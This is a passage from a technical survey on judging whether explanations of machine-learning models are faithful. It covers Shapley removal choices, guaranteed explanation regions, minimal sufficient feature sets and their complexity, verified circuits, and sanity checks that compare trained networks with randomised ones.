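| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are (0.5, 0) and the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25). Conditional removal gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Interventional removal correctly gives x₂ no credit, but it requires running the model on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur.

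A second model, s = x₂, would match the first on all real data. Interventional removal would assign the two models opposite attributions, while conditional removal would assign them identical ones. Someone who wants to know what information a prediction carries may accept the conditional answer. But that answer is wrong about x₂ as an account of what the model computes, and the error will matter if the two features ever differ.

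Realistic filling can also defeat a deletion test. If a rationale correctly identifies x₁ and the test refills it from x₂, the value returns to 1 and the score doesn't fall. *Back to the Baseline* makes this objection to using generative models to fill in photographs. A classifier might, for example, recognise huskies by the snow behind them. If an explanation correctly highlights the snow, the generative model will replace it with more snow, so the evidence remains. If another explanation wrongly highlights the dog, the generative model may paint snow over it and add evidence for the class.

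The simpler baselines tested in *Back to the Baseline* faced a trade-off: the more information they removed, the further they pushed the image from the training data. Most were also not neutral, because the network usually still predicted some class with confidence even when the baseline had replaced the whole image. The paper proposes a baseline image optimised for each network so that the activations feeding the final layer are close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying near the training data. But there is no ground truth to show whether the resulting rankings are more accurate, and a comparison of two networks would use two different baselines.

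### Reporting where an explanation holds

One can also choose an acceptable error first and then look for the neighbourhood where the explanation meets it. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) search for a box around the input, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They require 99% confidence that the explanation's output differs from the model's by less than a tolerance ε in at least 99% of the box's volume. A single test at that level needs 459 random points from the box, all within the tolerance. If less than 99% of the box were within the tolerance, the chance of passing would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. Because the search tests many boxes, they make each test stricter to keep the overall confidence at 99%.

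A user who receives such a box can check whether a new case falls inside it. The box also makes the cubic's competing explanations easier to interpret, though it doesn't settle which is better. With a tolerance of 0.1, the line with slope 0 holds from about −0.46 to 0.46, while the line with slope 0.6 holds only from −0.18 to 0.18. With a tolerance of 1, the line with slope 0 holds from −1 to 1, and the line with slope 0.6 from −1.2 to 1.2. (These figures ignore the 1% allowance.) Choosing a tolerance has replaced choosing a window, and it can also reverse the ranking. But it may be easier, since a lender is more likely to know what error in a risk score is acceptable than how wide a neighbourhood should be.

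Finding the largest possible box is impractical for more than a few features. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of model runs grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half the features, which is about 155 million for 30 features. Their algorithm builds up from boxes for smaller sets of features to find a large box, which may not be the largest. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, it needed roughly 245,000 model runs per explanation.

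In 2024, Havasi and colleagues tested whether the boxes expose a misleading explanation. On five tabular datasets, they took a linear explanation that gave one feature no weight and compared it with two versions of a random forest, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. The boxes were much shorter along that feature for the version that used it. The test included only inputs where the explanation clearly failed for that version, so the result shows that the boxes can reveal such failures, but not how often they do.

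The algorithm also samples the box evenly, so its guarantee covers a share of the box's volume rather than a share of real cases. If real cases cluster in the 1% of the box where the explanation fails, it could be wrong for most of them while the guarantee still holds.

### Perturbing only in ways the model was trained on

Another proposal is to change the model's training so that removing a feature produces a familiar input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

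- Agreement. The attribution predicts the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ.
- Validity. The model's training included the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

By this definition, a grey square over part of a photograph usually fails on validity. A gradient may fail on agreement, because it describes tiny changes and users usually ask about large ones. The definition requires anyone who calls an attribution faithful to name the interventions that matter, but it doesn't specify which ones those are.

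Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. During training, they replace random words or word fragments with a mask token, and the model learns to reconstruct the originals. The share of masked text varies from none to all, so a text with a few masks is an ordinary input for this model. To explain an output, they mask one token at a time and record the change in the logit. They credit earlier work with using masks this way during fine-tuning, and extend the method to the main training run.

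This addresses the out-of-distribution objection more directly than a better baseline can, but only for models trained in this way. Two of the earlier difficulties remain. Agreement is automatic for single masks, because the attribution consists of their measured effects. When the family includes masking several tokens together, agreement becomes a real test, but interactions between tokens can make the attribution fail it. In the earlier two-feature model, the attribution (3, 2) is exact for each feature alone but overstates the effect of removing both by 1, so it satisfies agreement only if ξ is at least 1.

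The other difficulty is that a model trained to reconstruct masked words learns to infer missing information from context. If a text contains the same clue twice, masking one copy may change the model's output very little, because the model can recover the clue from the other copy. Masking may therefore behave more like conditional removal than interventional removal, and give a low value to a word that the model uses when the word is present.

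## Sufficient and minimal sets of features with logical guarantees

Tests that remove or perturb features try only some of the values those features could take, and the verdict depends on which ones. A stricter definition covers them all. Write c(x) for the class that the model predicts on input x. A set of features S is a sufficient set for x if

$$c(x') = c(x) \quad \text{for every input } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

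A set of features S is sufficient if keeping its values unchanged guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. The sufficiency score covers only the case where the other words are missing, so a rationale can get a perfect score without being a sufficient set.

The whole input is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. A minimal sufficient set, also called a sufficient reason, prime-implicant explanation or abductive explanation, explains why the model made its prediction. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) also defines contrastive explanations, which explain why the model did not make a different prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they take other values.

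### An example with three features

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) shows how a small ReLU network can compute the logical formula "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃". We can read this as a lender's rule that approves anyone who has both a steady income and a guarantor, and anyone who has no debt. Suppose an applicant has a steady income, a guarantor and no debt, so the model approves the loan. The table lists every set of features that we could hold fixed at the applicant's values.

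| Held fixed | Free to change | Combinations of the free features that keep the approval |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | income, guarantor, debt | 5 of 8 |
| income | guarantor, debt | 3 of 4 |
| guarantor | income, debt | 3 of 4 |
| debt | income, guarantor | 4 of 4 |
| income, guarantor | debt | 2 of 2 |
| income, debt | guarantor | 2 of 2 |
| guarantor, debt | income | 2 of 2 |
| all three | nothing | 1 of 1 |

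The last five sets are sufficient. Only two are minimal, {debt} and {income, guarantor}, because the other three contain debt plus at least one other feature. In the first three rows, changing the free features can turn the approval into a rejection. The minimal sets of free features that can do this, {guarantor, debt} and {income, debt}, are the contrastive explanations.

Each family determines the other through hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a family. The minimal sets that hit both {guarantor, debt} and {income, debt} are {debt} and {income, guarantor}, which are the two minimal sufficient sets. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both {debt} and {income, guarantor} are {income, debt} and {guarantor, debt}, which are the two contrastive explanations.

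This works for any classifier. A set S is not sufficient exactly when changing features outside S can change the prediction, which means some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside S. So S is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives the duality from an older result about inconsistent logical formulas. A feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022), so either family is enough to show which features are relevant.

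### Minimal sets, smallest sets and how many there are

The set {income, guarantor} is minimal, but it isn't the smallest, because {debt} has only one member. Finding a minimal set takes one pass through the features:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Take one out and check whether the rest are still sufficient.
3. If they aren't, put it back.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature.

One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains features. If removing a feature early in the search would make the set insufficient, so would removing it later, when fewer features are left.

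The result depends on the order in which we try to remove features. If we try to remove debt first, we end with {income, guarantor}, and if we try income first, we end with {debt}. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, found the same effect with a network that reads handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. Their sets averaged 153 pixels when the search ordered the pixels by the network's sensitivity to them, 176 when it used Shapley values, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

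The smallest sufficient set isn't always unique either. Suppose a model approves an application that passes at least 6 of 11 checks, and an applicant passes all 11. Any six checks form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 462 of them, all the same size. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) likewise notes that a formula can have many prime implicants.

A completely faithful explanation therefore need not be unique. {debt} and {income, guarantor} have no feature in common, yet each is sufficient for approval. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed counted different top features as a disagreement, and by that standard these two explanations disagree completely. A reader can still draw a false conclusion from either one, because a minimal set shows that its features are enough, not that they are the only ones that matter. For example, someone who sees only {income,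 guarantor} may infer that debt played no part, although debt appears in both contrastive explanations.

### How hard the sets are to find

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out the computational complexity of answering such questions for models with yes-or-no features. They compared ReLU networks, perceptrons (linear classifiers with no hidden layers) and a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

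| Question | ReLU networks | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does a sufficient set of at most k features exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Can changing at most k features alter the prediction? | NP-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and for a problem in coNP, every "no" does. For example, a single altered input that flips the prediction proves that a set of features is not sufficient. Proving that the set is sufficient may require ruling out every combination of the free features, and 30 yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ would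 be in NP if we had a machine that instantly solved NP problems. The hardest problems in each class are called "complete".

For networks, then, finding the smallest sufficient set is probably harder than finding the smallest change that alters the prediction. People who want the smallest sufficient set can use the duality to start from such changes instead. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing contrastive examples and then a smallest hitting set is often more efficient than searching for the smallest explanation directly. The hitting-set step is itself NP-hard, but modern solvers can often handle it. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can list all contrastive explanations in polynomial time, but not all minimal sufficient sets.

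All these results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out fast answers for particular networks.

### What verification tools can prove

To prove that a set is sufficient for a real network, researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region produces a given kind of output. One simple technique computes a range of possible values for each neuron instead of a single value. Bassan and colleagues illustrate it with a small network and the input (0, 1, 1), for which class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. They hold the second and third features fixed and let the first vary from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying these ranges through to the output gives a score of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so class 2 always scores higher and the second and third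 features are a sufficient set. Overlapping ranges would not have shown whether the set was sufficient, because this technique can produce ranges wider than the true ones.

The one-pass search needs a separate proof for every feature. Bassan and colleagues speed it up by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If a proof fails on the smaller network, they look for an input where its range allows a different prediction and test that input on the original. If the original network's prediction changes, the feature stays in the set. Otherwise, they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

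They also weaken the requirement by letting the free pixels vary only within a small radius of their original values. The radius is 0.01 for the digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and 0.001 for the photographs (CIFAR-10). Pixel values in such benchmarks usually run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Pixels | Average size of set | Time with full network | Time with merging | Anchors' sets that were sufficient |
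|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% |

The sizes come from runs with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, so some of these sets may be sufficient but not yet minimal. Anchors, in the last column, is an earlier method that looks for nearly sufficient sets by sampling. It took about a second or less per image.

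The small radius limits what we can learn from these sets. On MNIST, the average set grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. If no change within the radius could alter the prediction, even the empty set would be sufficient, though the prediction could still depend on the image. A pixel may be essential for recognising a digit and still be left out of the set because changing it by 0.01 makes no difference. The sets therefore identify pixels that, when held fixed, keep the prediction the same under small changes to the others. These may not be the pixels a reader has in mind when asking why the network classified an image as a 7.

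Bassan and colleagues also report that, on the traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in their sets fell inside the annotated sign region, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, since the network may also have used the background.

### Sufficient with high probability

Anchors never promised a logical guarantee, so the last column holds it to a standard it wasn't built to meet. Its aim is closer to a relaxed definition, in which fixing S only has to preserve the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ:

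$$P_{y \sim \mu}\big(c(y) = c(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here μ is the perturbation distribution, and the choice of distribution can change the answer completely. Wäldchen and colleagues draw every feature independently and give its two values equal probability. In the lending table, fixing income then preserves the approval with probability 3/4, and fixing nothing preserves it with probability 5/8. With δ = 0.1, only the logically sufficient sets pass.

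Now suppose that only 10% of applicants have debt, and leave everything else unchanged, including the model and the applicant. A rejection requires debt and a missing income or guarantor, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. With no features fixed, the approval holds with probability 0.925, so the minimal set is empty. If we tighten δ to 0.05, the empty set fails, but each of the three features passes on its own.

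The relaxation doesn't make small sets easier to find in general. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of at most k features reaches a given probability is complete for NP^PP, a class they describe as beyond conventional computing. The difficulty comes from searching through the sets and, for each one, counting how many combinations of the other features' values preserve the prediction. Sampling can make the counting manageable if borderline cases don't matter. But even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning the entire input already achieves a factor of d, so no such algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

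Decision trees are easier. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that for them the same question is in NP.

The relaxed definition also loses monotonicity. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its two features are equal, and the input to be explained is (1, 1), under a distribution in which each feature independently equals 1 with probability 0.1. Fixing both features preserves the output with certainty, fixing only one preserves it with probability 0.1, and fixing neither preserves it with probability 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. If the required probability is 0.8, the one-pass search keeps both features because it can't remove either one alone, even though the empty set meets the requirement. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) therefore distinguishes between sets from which no single feature can be removed and sets with no adequate subset. It shows how to find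 the first kind in polynomial time for decision trees and some other classifiers.

### Guarantees for circuits

Circuits can lose monotonicity in the same way, because adding a component can spoil a calculation that worked without it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network of six components, v₁ to v₆, combined by exclusive or, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or. The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ on every input, and there are four grades of minimality:

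| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The quasi-minimal example here differs from the paper's, which uses the first five components. Removing any one of those five changes the output, so the paper's circuit is also locally minimal.

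Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input within a given radius of three reference images. They remove components one at a time by setting them to zero, and keep each removal only if the proof succeeds. For comparison, they run the same search but check only the three images, then test whether the resulting circuits stay within the tolerance over the whole region.

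| Network | Components | Size, checked on images only | Share that held over the region | Size, proven | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The guarantee added only one to three components on average, though the searches without proofs took less than a second. But for the three classifiers, it constrains only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 on GTSRB. The other logits are unconstrained, so a proven circuit could still predict a different class from the network. When Hadad and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, the proven circuits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

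A second kind of guarantee covers the values given to the components outside the circuit. The verifier checks every combination of values that these components take on inputs in a region, instead of fixing them at zero or their mean. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or means met this guarantee, depending on the network and the replacement value.

Combining both guarantees restores monotonicity under certain conditions, and the one-pass search then finds a subset-minimal circuit. One condition is that any mix of internal values from two inputs must be a combination that some single input could produce. This strong assumption fails when two neurons' values vary across inputs but always match each other, because taking one neuron's value from one input and the other's from a second can produce a mismatch.

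Where monotonicity holds, the hitting-set duality also applies to circuits. Hadad and colleagues looked for groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the MNIST network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits from the one-pass search matched this limit, so no smaller circuit can be faithful, provided monotonicity holds.

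All of these networks are small. Hadad and colleagues report that leading verifiers handle models with millions of parameters and routinely certify moderately large image networks, but transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are still very difficult to verify.

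## Sanity checks: does the explanation depend on the trained model?

Even when a network is too large for a verifier, we can change the model and check whether the explanation changes with it. This test takes much less computation, and some popular explanation methods fail it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The outline of a bird could therefore appear in such a map whatever the classifier had learned, so it does not show that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

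### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight randomisation test works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new attribution is to the original.

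Adebayo and colleagues also ran a variant that randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were.

The label test compares the original network with a second one of the same design, trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. The second network did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for both networks, the maps can't explain how images relate to their labels.

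Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using Spearman's coefficient, on both signed and absolute values, and two measures designed for images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch, and the other measure compares the directions of edges.

They tested several methods that earlier sections have described, plus three more. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. GradCAM makes a coarse heat map by weighting the outputs of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the class score responds to them. Guided GradCAM multiplies the other two together. These are the 2018 results for weights randomised from the output down:

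| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Stayed the same, even with every layer randomised (fail) |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Changed by signed rank correlation, but stayed similar by the other three measures |

When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the gradient and GradCAM maps again changed. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still had positive values over most of each handwritten digit.

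The results in the last row are split because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have brightness 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the trained network and −1, −1, 1 and 1 in the randomised one. Gradient times input gives (8, −4, 2, −1) for the trained network and (−8, −4, 2, 1) for the randomised one. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, it is −0.2. People who look at a map of absolute values would see no difference between the two networks, so for them the method has failed. The signed map contains information about the network, but *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some maps looked very similar even where a metric showed a difference.

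### What a pass is worth

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful. For example, a method that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then returned the random numbers as attributions, would pass because its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly present the tests as a way to reject methods for particular uses, such as debugging a model, rather than to decide which method is best.

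Researchers still use the test to support new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and takes the large change in the maps as a good sign. That change removes one reason to doubt the maps, but it is little evidence that they are right.

Even as a necessary condition, the test is valid only if randomising the network changes what a correct explanation would look like, and critics have found cases where it doesn't.

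### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its image. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one may well do so too because the image contains nothing else. Similar saliency maps for the two networks could therefore both be correct. Photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

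They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. Their remedy is to compare the networks across several tasks t that the image x could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[\phi(x; M_t) - \phi(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here φ(x; M) is the attribution for model M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. The original test uses only the ordinary task.

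Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks that require a trained network to use a specific part of the image, which an untrained network would not favor. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and in the second task it highlighted the photograph that determined the label. The plain gradient did the same, so the revised test did not favor either method.

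These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation's maps don't depend on the model at all, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the differences by looking at example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned about. The experiments don't fully answer the objection to using the method on ordinary photographs. If a map would look the same for a network that had learned nothing, the user can't learn from it what this network learned, even if the map happens to be correct. Yona and Greenfeld still require explanations to depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate existing methods.

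### Noise and surviving information

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues ran the weight test alongside a removal test that replaces parts of an image with a blurred copy. On three image networks, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the removal test. Guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the weight test. This reversal doesn't by itself show which test is at fault, because *Back to the Baseline* found that removal rankings also change with the replacement used. But Binder and colleagues identify two faults in the weight test.

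One is that it rewards noise. For two patches A and B, the similarity index is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where m compares the means of the two patches and equals 1 if they are the same, cov is the covariance, var is the variance, and C is a constant. If both patches have the same mean and a variance of 1, and C is small, the index is close to the covariance. Two related patches with a covariance of 0.8 score about 0.8, while two unrelated patches of noise score about 0. Low similarity counts as good in this test, so noise gets an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and covariances that are not negative, the expected size of the index is smallest when the covariance is zero. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect that noise. The test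 can't separate this from a real response to the new weights.

The other fault is that randomising from the output down leaves much of the network's computation unchanged. Suppose the lower layers compute h = 3x₁ + x₂ and ignore a third feature, and the top layer returns 2h. The gradient is (6, 2, 0). If randomisation changes the top weight from 2 to 0.7, the gradient becomes (2.1, 0.7, 0). Both gradients are correct, but they rank the features in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 and a correct explanation fails the test. Real top layers combine many such quantities, which weakens the effect, but they cannot restore a feature that the lower layers have discarded, so a faithful method should give that feature zero before and after randomisation.

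Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of one such network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. Because the model had changed only in part, a completely different explanation would have misrepresented it.

This second criticism applies only to the partly randomised stages, so it is no defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same in 2018 even after every layer was randomised. The network's architecture offers a better defence. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional filter and found that its gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units differs between edges and uniform areas, so edges show up in the map even when the filter is random. A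 map of edges may therefore describe an untrained network accurately, but it can't show what training added.

### Revised versions of the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each method's attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy attributions. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers can't pass their information on. In the experiments, averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore accounts for some of the original differences, but most of the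 gap remained.

Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here e and ê are the attributions before and after randomisation. To compute ξ, one sorts the attribution values into B bins, where p_i is the share of values in bin i. A positive result counts in the method's favour, on the reasoning that a random network has less informative output and should therefore have a less informative explanation. Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best.

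This avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but it ignores where the values are. If a map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the highlighted pixel moves to the other end of the image, but ξ stays the same and the score is zero. The score is also valid only if the trained network has a simpler explanation than the network with random weights. If a linear model already gives many features widely varying weights, randomising those weights might not make its attribution more complex, and the correct attribution would then score badly.

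### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Newer tools that describe a network's internal features can also produce sensible-looking results for a network that has learned nothing. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, corresponds to a concept the model uses. To check this, they have a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then test whether the description predicts which other words activate it.

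In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to trained Pythia language models and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions predicted activations about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the descriptions then did little better than chance. Smaller models showed a larger gap between trained and random weights, in line with earlier work on one-layer models.

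Latents in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few word fragments, even in later layers, where the trained models' latents responded to a wider range. A latent that responds only to "serendipitous" is easy to describe, and the description can be accurate even for a random network that merely passes the word's identity along. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be describing such a network faithfully, so a high score is not evidence of something the model learned.

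In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on description quality, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When they used latents to edit the model's stored information about a topic, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

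One of the random baselines, which lost only about 6% on reconstructing the activations, could still have learned a good deal. It lets each direction move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stays at or above 0.8. A direction could meet this limit by adding 0.8 times its random starting unit vector to 0.6 times a useful unit vector at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to the useful vector would then be 0.6.

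Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. These results are evidence against the scores as much as the autoencoders, since a score that hardly changes when parts of an autoencoder are random can't be used to judge what those parts have learned.

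### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of spots it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar safeguards. Its proposal is to run the entire method on many randomised networks and ask how often they produce a result as good as the trained network's. If T_obs is the trained network's result and T₁ to T_B are the results from B random networks, the p-value is

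$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore do better than guessing by using information that was already in the network's input, rather than anything the network computed.

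The result of a randomisation test depends on which trained parts the randomised model keeps. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better. This comparison tests whether the later layers add anything to the word vectors. Randomising the word vectors too would test whether training as a whole made a difference, and the trained model would probably then look better at every layer.

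False findings of this kind can remain even when the test randomises all the weights, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims that none can. At a threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of random networks pass the test, and more do if someone tests many layers and reports the best. A standard correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach, and the paper used 100. It notes that the test is valid for any number of random networks and that 20 can give a p-value just below 0.05, but 20 are enough only for a single test.

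*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) builds such controls into its method for reading concepts from a model's neurons, requiring two null tests to pass before anyone interprets the results. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all do so. If two separate pathways in a network can each produce the same output, an explanation that names either one could do far better than chance, and comparing it with more random networks would not show which pathway the model relies on.

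## Experiments in which metrics rank the same methods differently

Krishna and colleagues described a "disagreement problem" between explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. Metrics can also disagree, by ranking the same methods in different orders. People sometimes confuse the two problems, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses the same name for both. If every metric scored SHAP above LIME, the two methods would still disagree, but users would have a reason to choose SHAP, which they lose when the metrics rank the methods differently.

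Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement between methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They attribute most of it to the methods measuring different things, so two methods can disagree without either being unfaithful.

### Does one metric rank methods consistently?

Before comparing metrics with each other, one can ask whether a single metric ranks methods the same way from one image to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, did this with statistics from psychological testing. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each explanation method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all of them. They looked at three kinds of reliability:

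- Inter-rater reliability: different images produce the same ranking of methods.
- Inter-method reliability: the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
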